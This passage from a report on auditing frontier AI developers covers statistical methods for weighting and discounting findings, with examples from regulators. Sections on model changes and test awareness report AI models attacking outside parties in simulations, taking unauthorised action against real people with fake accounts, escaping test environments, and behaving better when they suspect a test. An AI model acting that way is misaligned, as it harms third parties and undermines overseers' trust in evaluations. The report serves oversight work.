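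A workable scale might have three levels. A deficiency would be critical if it could plausibly allow or conceal a catastrophic harm and no other control would prevent this. It would be medium if it weakened a control that other controls back up, or made it harder to learn from an incident, and minor if it had no plausible effect on harm. The purged logs rate as medium on this scale, as they did in the original.

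In the medical audit, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical and only one was peripheral. The researchers warn that this reflects how they assembled the graded set, not the mix of errors in general. A grade that covers 77% of findings also does little to help set priorities. The researchers also rated importance on a separate scale, and the two sets of ratings differed. In a group of 111 findings about omitted allergies and medication, 96 received the top grade for severity but only 71 received the top grade for importance. The researchers kept both ratings. Two auditors grading the same deficiency could likewise work separately and record where they differ.

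### Exposure and raw counts

Suppose an auditor tests 30 access controls and finds 12 failures, and tests four incident-response controls and finds three. Access control has four times as many failures, but incident response has the higher failure rate, at 75% compared with 40%. Neither ranking is reliable, because the auditor tested only four incident-response controls.

American truck regulators have faced the same problem with far more data. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) scores trucking companies partly on violations found at roadside inspections. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most companies run few vehicles and are rarely inspected, so their violation rates are too imprecise to compare. Many companies that FMCSA had identified as high risk did not crash afterwards, according to GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014). Rates also varied more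 among companies with few inspections. A high rate for one of these companies may reflect real danger, an imprecise estimate or both, according to CCJ's *GAO report slides*.

GAO found that FMCSA could identify dangerous companies better if it scored only those with more information, though it would then score fewer companies. In a slide presentation, FMCSA put the threshold at 20 or more inspections and objected that GAO was focusing on large companies and treating the absence of a crash as the absence of risk. The second objection is a strong one. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) notes that a company may have few observed crashes in a period even though its risk is high. This is even more true of catastrophic risks from AI.

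A minimum of 20 tests would be impractical for most audits of frontier developers. It would exclude incident response from the example, and perhaps most other units too.

Exposure also depends on how thoroughly each control is tested, not only on the number of tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out material deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Ten controls that a manager confirmed in an interview therefore count as less exposure than ten tested on live systems, and the record should distinguish them.

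Repeating a test may also give a different result. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. For tests whose results may vary, the auditor should record the number of runs as well as the result.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps the small unit in the comparison but moves its estimated failure rate toward the usual rate. Three failures in four tests might come from a very bad unit, or from a moderately bad one and some bad luck. If controls usually fail about 20% of the time, the second explanation deserves some weight, so the best estimate lies somewhere between 20% and 75%. The fewer the tests, the closer the estimate should be to 20%.

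The usual tool for this calculation is a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. The starting distribution, or prior, represents what the auditor believed before the tests. A Beta(2,8) prior has the same effect as ten earlier tests with two failures and eight passes. Its average is 2/10, or 20%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 3% and 48%, so it allows units to differ a good deal. To update it, the auditor adds the new failures to the first number and the new passes to the second.

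Incident response, with three failures and one pass, gives Beta(5,9), which has an average of 5/14, or 36%. Access control, with 12 failures and 18 passes, gives Beta(14,26), which has an average of 14/40, or 35%.

| | Incident response | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 of 4 | 12 of 30 |
| Raw failure rate | 75% | 40% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 36% | 35% |
| Range with 95% probability | 14% to 61% | 21% to 50% |
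| Probability that the true rate exceeds 20% | 90% | 98% |

The 35-point gap has almost disappeared, and the two units are now about equally likely to be the worse one. The auditor can be more confident that access control is worse than average, while incident response could be anywhere from fairly good to very poor.

Four tests are too few to settle which area is worse, so the ranking depends on the prior, especially on how many earlier tests it represents. If the auditor keeps the 20% average but gives it the weight of five tests, the estimates are 44% for incident response and 37% for access control. With the weight of 20 tests, they are 29% and 32%, making access control the worse area.

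The best protection is to fix the prior before the year's results arrive, publish the estimates under both a weaker and a stronger prior, and treat any ranking that reverses between the two as undecided. Ideally, the prior's weight would come from data on how much true failure rates vary between units. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes such estimates for England's hospital regulator, which could compare about 160 hospital trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals). Estimates based on perhaps a dozen units at each of a handful of developers will be rough. The 20% should also come from other units or earlier years, because otherwise the same failures count twice.

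It is also reasonable to object to using shrinkage in safety work at all, because it gives the least-tested units the benefit of the doubt. If a developer allows few tests, shrinkage will pull its bad results towards the average. Publishing the range along with the estimate addresses part of this problem, since a possible failure rate of 61% should not reassure anyone, but addressing the rest requires more testing.

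### Trends and clean results

Suppose capability testing failed two of ten checks last year and five of ten this year. The failure rate has more than doubled, which looks like a trend.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. There are 77,520 ways to distribute the seven failures at random among the 20 checks, and in 27,120 of them the split between the two years is at least as uneven as two and five, in either direction. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35. A difference this large would appear about a third of the time even if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

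A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the failure rate is unchanged. If the true rate had risen from 20% to 50%, ten checks a year would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 13% of the time, so an auditor who waited for statistical significance would miss most deteriorations of that size. With 30 checks a year, an observed rise from 20% to 50% would give a p-value of about 0.03.

A clean result can mislead as well. A unit with a true failure rate of 26% would still pass all ten of its tests about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten passes in ten tests therefore give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, which is higher than the average in the example. The auditor would need 29 tests without a failure to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

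These calculations assume that the auditor picked the occasions to test at random from many similar ones. If the developer chose which ten release reviews to hand over, the bound is not valid.

### Chance clusters and shared causes

If an auditor compares twelve independent units, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Across six developers with twelve units each, the auditor would make 72 comparisons and get between three and four false alarms on average.

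Spiegelhalter and colleagues, for example, looked at changes in infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the limits that should contain 95% of them, but chance alone would put about 8.4 there. Roughly half of the apparent outliers could therefore have been false alarms, and no one could tell which from the data alone. Only three trusts fell outside the stricter 99.8% limits.

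One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the share of flagged units that are false alarms. In the regulator's monitoring of hospital deaths, keeping that share below 10% generally led to a p-value threshold near 0.001, which the regulator then adopted as a fixed rule. Hospitals produce enough data for this to work, but in an audit with ten tests a year, a unit would have to go from no failures to eight to reach that threshold. A strict correction would leave an auditor of frontier developers with almost nothing to report, so it seems better for the auditor to state how many comparisons they made and treat each flag as a reason to run new tests. A pattern that recurs in those tests is much more likely to be a real cluster.

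A flag may also come from comparing developers whose circumstances differ. After the family doctor Harold Shipman was found to have murdered patients, a pilot study that monitored doctors' death rates flagged many who turned out to be blameless. Some, for instance, looked after elderly patients in care homes. Similarly, a developer that runs many more agents than its rivals could have more containment failures even if its containment is no worse.

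Extreme results also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect known as regression to the mean. Targets for reducing MRSA in England's hospitals were based on a single year. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases in 2002–2003 but only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38, missing its target three years running. The baseline was probably a lucky year, so things at the hospital may not have got worse.

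Audits are more likely to have the reverse problem, in which an unlucky year makes the next look like an improvement. In the example, incident response failed three of four tests, but after shrinkage we would expect only about 1.4 failures in the next four, even if the developer fixes nothing. A fall from three failures to one is therefore poor evidence of remediation. Auditors will regularly see such false improvements if they choose units for re-examination because they did badly.

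All of these methods also assume that the tests are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the 30 access-control tests covered six computer systems, with five tests each. Tests on the same system share an administrator and a configuration, so they tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation within a system is 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 30 tests provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Treating 12 of 30 as four of ten lowers the estimate from 35% to 30% and widens the range to 13%–51%.

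Spiegelhalter and colleagues handle overlapping hospital indicators in a similar way. They weight each indicator by one divided by the sum of its correlations with every indicator in the set, including itself. Three indicators that always move together and are unrelated to the rest each get a weight of one third, so together they count as one indicator.

Discounting failures that share a cause makes sense when estimating a rate, but it can hide how widely that cause affects the developer's systems, which a planner most needs to know. If all 12 access-control failures came from one faulty template, the developer has a single deficiency affecting multiple systems, and one repair might fix them all. The same template may also govern systems that nobody tested. The auditor should therefore report the number of distinct causes next to the number of failed tests.

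### How inspectors affect the counts

A deficiency enters the record only if someone notices it and decides to write it down. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied inspections of medical-device plants over seven years. Inspection results predicted later recalls, but they became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third.

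Siemsen suggested in Today's Medical Developments that plants relax their standards because their managers and a returning investigator become familiar with each other. Officials may also be sending the same investigator back to plants that already worry them. The figure for third visits also rests on much less data. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 4,767 inspections, of which 1,285 were second visits and 171 were third visits.

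Ball pointed out that a fall in violations can't show whether a plant has improved or its investigator has become complacent, so the study used recalls, which are hard to manipulate. Frontier developers have no equivalent outcome that occurs often enough to use. If METR's reports on Anthropic grow milder over the next few years, outsiders will have trouble telling whether Anthropic has improved or METR has become complacent.

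Training, by contrast, raises counts. Research by Jeffrey Macher and Jackson Nickerson on drug plants, as reported by Pharma Manufacturing, found that FDA investigators with more training recorded more noncompliance. This probably matters more for AI than for drugs, because AI auditors are new to the work and should improve quickly. Recorded deficiencies could rise for several years simply because auditors are getting better at finding them.

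An inspector's schedule can affect how many violations they cite. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Each further inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15% fewer citations, and inspections likely to run past the end of the shift produced 5.07% fewer. Inspectors' impressions also carried over between establishments, with each extra violation at one raising citations at the next, unrelated one by 1.51%. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the day's schedule disappeared and the carry-over between establishments doubled.

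Effects of this size hardly matter in a small audit, where 5% of five failures is a quarter of a failure. The timing effects also don't transfer directly, because an audit of a frontier developer lasts weeks and its auditors don't visit several companies in a day. The carry-over effect might transfer, since a team that has just found serious gaps in one developer's monitoring may look harder at the next developer's.

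Differences between auditors' methods and incentives are likely to matter more. A GAO review summarised by Overdrive found that truck companies' scores are inconsistent partly because states inspect and enforce differently. Ibanez and Toffel also cite earlier studies showing that private inspectors' scrutiny depends on who hires and pays them, how much competition they face, and whether they can sell the client other services. Under the Illinois Act, the developer hires the auditor. If a developer reports fewer deficiencies after changing auditors, it may have improved or may have hired a more lenient auditor.

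The record should include who did each test and how long it took. A second auditor could repeat a few tests without knowing the first result, which would show how often two people disagree about the same control. When a developer changes auditors, the outgoing and incoming teams could both test the same few controls. Ball, Siemsen and Shah propose rotating investigators, but that could lose valuable knowledge when few people understand a developer's systems. Rotating staff between units within one audit team might keep most of that knowledge while reducing familiarity.

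### When one severe finding should come first

Suppose that 29 of 30 access-control tests pass. In the failed test, the auditor uses an ordinary employee's account to copy a frontier model's weights to an outside computer. With the Beta(2,8) prior, the estimated failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, well below the average of 20%. That rate places access control among the developer's better units, even though a thief needs only one route and the weights cannot be recovered once copied.

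A single finding should outweigh the failure rate when the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible and the auditor has shown that existing controls would not stop it. The failure rate helps show whether a weakness is common, but a weakness this serious matters even if it is rare. The exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI's monitoring comes close to this standard if no other control would have caught those actions. Only someone with access to the full report could judge whether another control would have done so.

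The exception has to stay narrow, or auditors will find that most of their deficiencies qualify. They should write down its conditions before the audit starts and have a second person reproduce the finding. Reproducing a demonstrated exploit may take only hours. They should also check whether another control would have stopped the harm.

The developer deserves a chance to explain, but with a short deadline. Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust triggered repeated alerts for high death rates from mid-2007 and kept attributing them to problems with its data coding. The regulator did not open an investigation until March 2008, and then found that the excess deaths were real and sustained.

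## Discounting old findings when models, rules and tests change

The estimates above give a test from last year the same weight as one from last week. That is hard to defend at a frontier developer, because much of what the auditor tested may no longer exist. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit cycle spans about three releases. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 in November.

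Changes in models, rules or tests can make recorded deficiencies rise when controls are no worse, or fall when controls are no better. An auditor should correct for these effects where possible and otherwise give old results less weight.

### A new model or new software

Many controls are tested only when a model does something they are meant to stop. Suppose agents try to leave their test environment 40 times in a year and containment fails ten times. The next model tries four times, and containment fails once. Failures have fallen by 90%, but containment still fails in a quarter of attempts, so failures will rise again if a later model tries more often. An auditor can see this only if the register includes attempts as well as failures.

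The rate of attempted attacks can vary widely between models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and counted how often each tried to attack parties outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier, because when it stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than the limits of the task.

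Changes to the software around a model cause similar problems. Fable 5.2 is the version of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic offers to the general public, with stricter safeguards. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and an auditor can't tell which from the total. The auditor could find out by sending the same harmful and harmless requests through both versions. The same method works for models if the developer keeps the old version available for testing.

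### A rewritten safety framework

If auditors judge a developer against its own framework, the developer can lower its deficiency count by editing the framework. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers described a retreat from pause commitments. Auditors who would once have checked whether a developer paused as promised may no longer have a commitment to check against.

Suppose an auditor tests 20 commitments and finds four breached. The developer deletes three of those four from its framework and changes nothing else. Next year's audit finds one breach in 17 commitments, so the breach rate falls from 20% to 6%. If the developer had kept all 20 and added five new ones, three of which it did not yet meet, the rate would have risen to 28%, even though its practices were no worse and it had promised more.

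The auditor can expose both effects by scoring this year's evidence against both the old and new frameworks. The first developer still has four breaches in 20 under the old framework, so the fall disappears. The register should then record the three missing findings as "criterion withdrawn" rather than "fixed". An auditor whose contract covers only the current framework can at least compare the two texts and list what the developer removed.

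Risk grades can change too. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated as very low the model's alignment risk, meaning the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions. In September, Anthropic rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.1 because recent incident disclosures had made the company less certain. These are different models, but the stated reason concerns Anthropic's knowledge as well as the model's behavior. A planner who recorded only the grade could mistake the company's greater uncertainty for evidence that the newer model behaved worse.

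### Better access and methods

METR has had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since October, so its future reports will probably contain more findings. An auditor can distinguish the effect of greater access from a decline in safety by checking when each weakness began, which configuration histories and dated policies often show. If a faulty access template dates from 2025 and the auditor first notices it in 2027, the 2026 audit missed it, so the new finding isn't evidence that safety declined. Where the date is unknown, a second team could repeat part of the audit using only the documents and interviews that last year's team had.

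Audit methods also change quickly. For its April 2026 system card, Anthropic added real computer tools to its automated audit of model behaviour, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card. Earlier scores are comparable with later ones only if Anthropic reran the older models. A change of method can greatly affect results. In the AISI study, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45%. An auditor who switched from the first measure to the second would report a more than twentyfold rise for the same model.

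Faulty tests can inflate a failure count until someone fixes them. AISI began that study after Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people during an exercise in July 2026. Some of the exercise's instructions mistakenly prohibited the route to the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried that route anyway in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Correcting the instructions would probably lower the failure count even if the model didn't change. The seven failures still matter because the model broke an explicit rule, but an auditor shouldn't compare them with results from a corrected test. The count also depends on whether auditors count runs or actions, since AISI confirmed 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs.

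Better methods usually raise the number of findings, but oversight can also get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. If reviewers can see less of what a model does, they will record fewer problems. One way to check for this is to plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records each year and measure what share the reviewers catch.

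### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failures will decrease more in tests than in ordinary use.

Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise found that Anthropic's later models behaved better and were more aware of being evaluated, and could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed.

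Both explanations may be partly right, as they were for an earlier model. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced when it recognised a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement. Weakening these signals seems the best available way to tell a real fall in misbehaviour from an apparent one, because it changes the model's awareness without changing the test. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

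Test awareness may have only a small effect on behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was significantly more aware of being tested than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The size of the effect is unclear for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company published how often awareness occurred but little or nothing on how it changed the model's behaviour.

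Published rates of awareness range from 2% to 96%. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported the highest rate, which comes from AISI's testing of Mythos 5.2 before its release.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model called out the test or refused to answer | About 13% | Transformer |
| Mythos 5 | Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
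| Mythos 5 | It identified an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal readouts linked awareness to a concrete choice | 43% | cheema |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | It considered, during one test, whether it was under evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网科技 |

Each of these rows measures something different, so they don't form a trend. Anthropic did apply the same measure behind the 43% to earlier models, so that figure can be compared with the results for Opus 5.5 (36%), Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5 (32%).

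Awareness of being tested can also cause a false rise in deficiencies, because a model that treats everything around it as simulated may do things it would not do elsewhere. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may overstate the risk in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated and acted against them.

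Auditors can also compare test results with records from ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models do not detect that they are being observed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. That objection matters most for catastrophic harms, which auditors need to anticipate. For common behaviour, a sample from ordinary use is still a good check on whether a fall in test failures is real.

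### How fast assurance decays

Evaluation awareness mainly affects findings about models, but it doesn't affect a finding that a manager skipped a release review. Findings at different levels may therefore stay useful for different lengths of time. Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly assurance (justified confidence that controls work) decays at each level.

| Level | Rate of decay | Their reason | Suggested frequency of audits |
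|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | Model designs and ways around safeguards keep changing | Quarterly or twice a year, for selected high-risk areas |
| System | Medium | Logging, access control and monitoring change more slowly | Yearly if stable, more often if changing fast |
| Governance | Low | Decision rights and oversight structures seldom change | Yearly |

The case for discounting old findings is strongest when models change. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattackers who closely directed its model. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. If a test that summer had found no weakness in a model's resistance to such misuse, the result would have been poor evidence by winter.

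However, this reasoning applies better to passes than to failures. When attackers find a new way around a filter, an earlier pass becomes less reliable, but an earlier failure remains informative until the developer repairs or replaces the filter, or the threat disappears.

The ranking of the other two levels is less certain. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood tested it, so some system-level findings may have been out of date before publication. Governance can also change quickly. A governance audit completed in November 2026 at one of the six White House Accord companies would soon be out of date, because the Accord's new teams and committees are due within weeks.

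Gomez and colleagues' examples also suggest a gap between structure and practice. They note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that reorganisation on this scale can pull staff away from established processes. They also cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, and an auditor could have confirmed every year that these documents existed, but the company left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

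Gomez and colleagues' ranking seems reasonable for the design of controls, but whether staff follow a governance rule may change as fast as anything at the system level. They reached the ranking by argument, because nobody has repeated the same audit at a frontier developer often enough to measure how quickly findings go out of date.

### Conditions on an audit's conclusions

An auditor can also say in advance what would make a conclusion out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding should list its validity conditions, the facts it depends on, and should lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

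For example, an auditor might conclude that a developer's access controls adequately protect its model weights. That conclusion could hold for up to 12 months, as long as the developer keeps the same login system, stores the weights at the same sites and does not give a new group of agents access to them. The developer can confirm these conditions without repeating the audit. It would need to be required to tell the auditor when one changes, since the auditor may not be on site to notice. A lapsed condition can also reopen an audit plan.

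The conditions under which a finding holds have to be neither too narrow nor too broad. If a finding about incident response holds only for one exact model version, it will lapse with every update, even though the response team and its procedures haven't changed. But a finding about a filter may never lapse if it holds for "the Claude family".

Automatic expiry suits clean findings better than adverse ones. If a deficiency disappeared from the register whenever the developer changed the system involved, the developer could remove it with a cosmetic change. When the conditions on an adverse finding no longer hold, the auditor should mark the deficiency's current state as unknown and keep the finding open until someone has tested the new system.

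Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep assessments of slow-changing elements, such as governance and safety culture, with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would then need to rely on less old evidence, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### A discounting rule

The simplest rule is to multiply last year's failures and passes by the same weight, between zero and one, before adding them to the prior. Statisticians call this a power prior. In the earlier example, an auditor found 12 failures in 30 access-control tests. At half weight, these count as 6 failures in 15 tests, so the Beta(2,8) prior becomes Beta(8,17). The estimated failure rate is 8/25, or 32%, compared with 35% at full weight.

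The last column of the table shows what happens if the auditor then tests ten access controls this year and finds one failure.

| Weight of last year's tests | Last year's tests count as | Estimate | Range with 95% probability | Estimate after one new failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 failures in 30 | 35% | 21% to 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 6 in 15 | 32% | 16% to 51% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 3 in 7.5 | 29% | 11% to 51% | 22% |
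| 0 | Nothing | 20% | 3% to 48% | 15% |

Before the new tests, halving the weight moves the estimate by only three points. It mainly widens the range, which is appropriate because the auditor knows less about the developer's present state. The new tests then have more influence, lowering the estimate by about six points at half weight, compared with five at full weight.

If the auditor halves the weight again each year, tests from two years ago count for a quarter and tests from three years ago for an eighth. An auditor who runs 30 tests a year will then never have more than 60 tests' worth of evidence (30 + 15 + 7.5 + ...), however long the record. This discounting limits how precise the estimate can become, but it also prevents good results from five years ago from hiding a recent decline.

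Discounting can change which unit looks worse, even without new evidence. At full weight, incident response had an estimated failure rate of 36% and access control 35%. At half weight, the estimates drop to 29% and 32%. Incident response drops further because it had only four tests. The weights, like the prior, should be fixed in advance, and a ranking that reverses when either changes should be treated as undecided.

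There are no data for calculating the right weight for a frontier developer, so half is a judgement. If the auditor has already rescored old evidence under a new framework or test, discounting it for the same change would count that change twice. A severe deficiency that nobody has verified as fixed should keep its priority whatever the weight.

### Gradual discounting or a full reset

Gradual discounting suits changes that build up without a clear date, such as staff turnover or small adjustments to a system's settings. A reset, which sets the weight of old findings to zero, suits a material change that replaces what the auditor tested. If a developer installs a new login system, results from the old one show little about the new one's settings, though they may still show something about the team that runs both.

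A reset can be too generous because it treats a unit with a bad record as an average one. In the example, it lowers the estimate for access control from 35% to the 20% average. The range around that estimate, 3% to 48%, better reflects what is known. Because it is so wide, the auditor should test the new system soon rather than drop access control from the plan.

The reset should also cover only what changed. In the earlier case of 30 tests spread evenly over six computer systems, suppose the developer replaces two systems that accounted for seven of the 12 failures. The auditor would keep the results for the other four systems, with five failures in 20 tests, which gives Beta(7,23) and an estimated failure rate of 23%. The estimate for the two new systems would start again from the prior.

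Resets should be rarer for governance findings. A new model does not change who can overrule the safety team, so a flaw in that rule may affect one release after another until someone rewrites it. Governance evidence also accumulates slowly. An auditor can run hundreds of tests on a model in a day, but a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year. With five decisions a year, three years of reviews provide 15 observations at full weight. If the weight falls by half each year, those 15 are equivalent to fewer than nine full-weight observations. If it falls by a quarter each year, they are equivalent to between 11 and 12.

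This higher weight is easiest to justify while the people and the written rules stay the same. If the developer replaces its safety committee, the auditor should reset findings about how the old committee behaved but keep findings about rules the new committee has inherited.

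## Rules that established inspectorates use to redirect inspections

After recording findings and deciding how much weight the old ones still carry, an auditor needs a rule for turning them into next year's plan. Three American inspectorates have each used a different kind of rule for about twenty years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress set up to oversee the firms that audit public companies, keeps a list of areas to focus on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moves a power plant to more intensive levels of inspection when its findings pass fixed thresholds. The FDA gives each drug plant a risk score and inspects the highest-ranked plants first. The nearest precedent among technology companies is in the European Union, where the largest online platforms must be audited every year.

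### The focus list: audit firms

Findings affect what PCAOB inspectors examine at a firm, but not how often they visit. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and inspects most smaller firms at least once every three years. Under its procedures for 2026, inspectors make two choices in which the firm has no say. They first choose which of the firm's completed audits to review, generally using both risk-based and random selection. They then choose which parts of each audit to examine, favouring those that are complex, carry a higher risk of serious misstatement or have had recurring deficiencies.

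In each year from 2022 to 2024, PCAOB inspectors chose about three quarters of the audits they reviewed at annually inspected firms based on risk, and 16% to 21% at random, according to the *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). A "target team" that studies emerging topics chose the other 5% or 6%.

Earlier deficiencies count at both stages. In *Staff Priorities for 2025 Inspections and Interactions With Audit Committees* (2024), PCAOB staff planned to favour industries where they had previously found more deficiencies, as well as those with specialised accounting, economic uncertainty or companies at risk of failing. They named finance, real estate and information technology.

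Inspectorates can also use a trend to choose what to inspect before they know whether the trend is bad. Auditors must disclose "critical audit matters", the especially difficult judgements in an audit, and the average number per report had been falling. In 2024 inspectors selected some audits to find out why. They reached no firm answer, so they planned to keep selecting audits that reported one such matter or none. An auditor of frontier developers could do the same when a company's incident reports become rare, since the cause might be fewer incidents or less reporting.

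The PCAOB does not publish a threshold number of deficiencies for adding an area to the list or removing it. Its staff decide, which lets them act on a handful of findings but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they applied the rule evenly. To avoid looking only where they have looked before, inspectors also examine some "non-traditional" areas, which they have seldom reviewed or which have drawn no recent criticism of the firm's quality control. In each year from 2022 to 2024, between 10% and 15% of these areas had a deficiency, which inspectors would have missed if they had reviewed only areas with known problems.

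An area leaves the list when staff no longer consider it a problem, which they can check by returning to audits of the same companies. Only weaknesses in a firm's quality control system have a formal deadline. The PCAOB keeps those criticisms private for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not addressed them to the board's satisfaction.

This process is slow. In an example that PCAOB staff prepared for discussion in 2026, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and the report is dated 31 March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to correct its quality control, and the board aims to rule on the correction from July 2027. Inspectors would start two more annual inspections before they knew whether the board accepted the correction. Past rulings have come between four months and three years after the firm's deadline. Gomez and colleagues cite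 a pace of one major release every 110 days, at which a frontier developer would release eight or nine models between the end of 2024 and July 2027.

In June 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, criticised it for inferring conclusions about a firm from a limited, non-statistical sample of audits, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, also cautions that results may not represent a firm's audits or allow comparison between firms and years. The PCAOB has long replied that it does not intend its reports as a balanced report card. That seems a fair defence of the focus list, because inspectors can use a sample chosen for risk to decide where to return, even if they can't use it to rank firms.

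It would be more damaging if findings were removed before they reached the list. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and up to 30 more to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final one. After the rate of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one cycle, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggested that the board or the SEC might have removed findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and the law keeps the challenges confidential. An AI auditor could reduce such doubts by keeping each draft finding and the reason for any change, so that a successor can see both.

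### What the PCAOB is changing

The PCAOB is moving from reviewing individual audits towards testing firms' quality control systems. The SEC approved amendments to the underlying standard, QC 1000, on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Deloitte, *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, 2026). The board has also approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, and the July draft of that plan made quality control systems the focus of inspections.

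How this will change selection is still undecided. Staff slides that the PCAOB (2026) released in August outline one possibility, which the board has not adopted. Inspectors would first assess each firm's risk based on its clients, people and culture, quality control, and outside signals such as past inspection results. That assessment would then determine the amount of inspection work.

| Annually inspected firm | Audits reviewed before targeted additions | Tests of quality control | Use of the firm's own testing |
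|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 10 to 25 | Key controls, smaller sample | Allowed, if inspectors repeat some of it |
| Higher risk | 25 to 60 | Key controls and others that the risks point to, larger sample | Not allowed |

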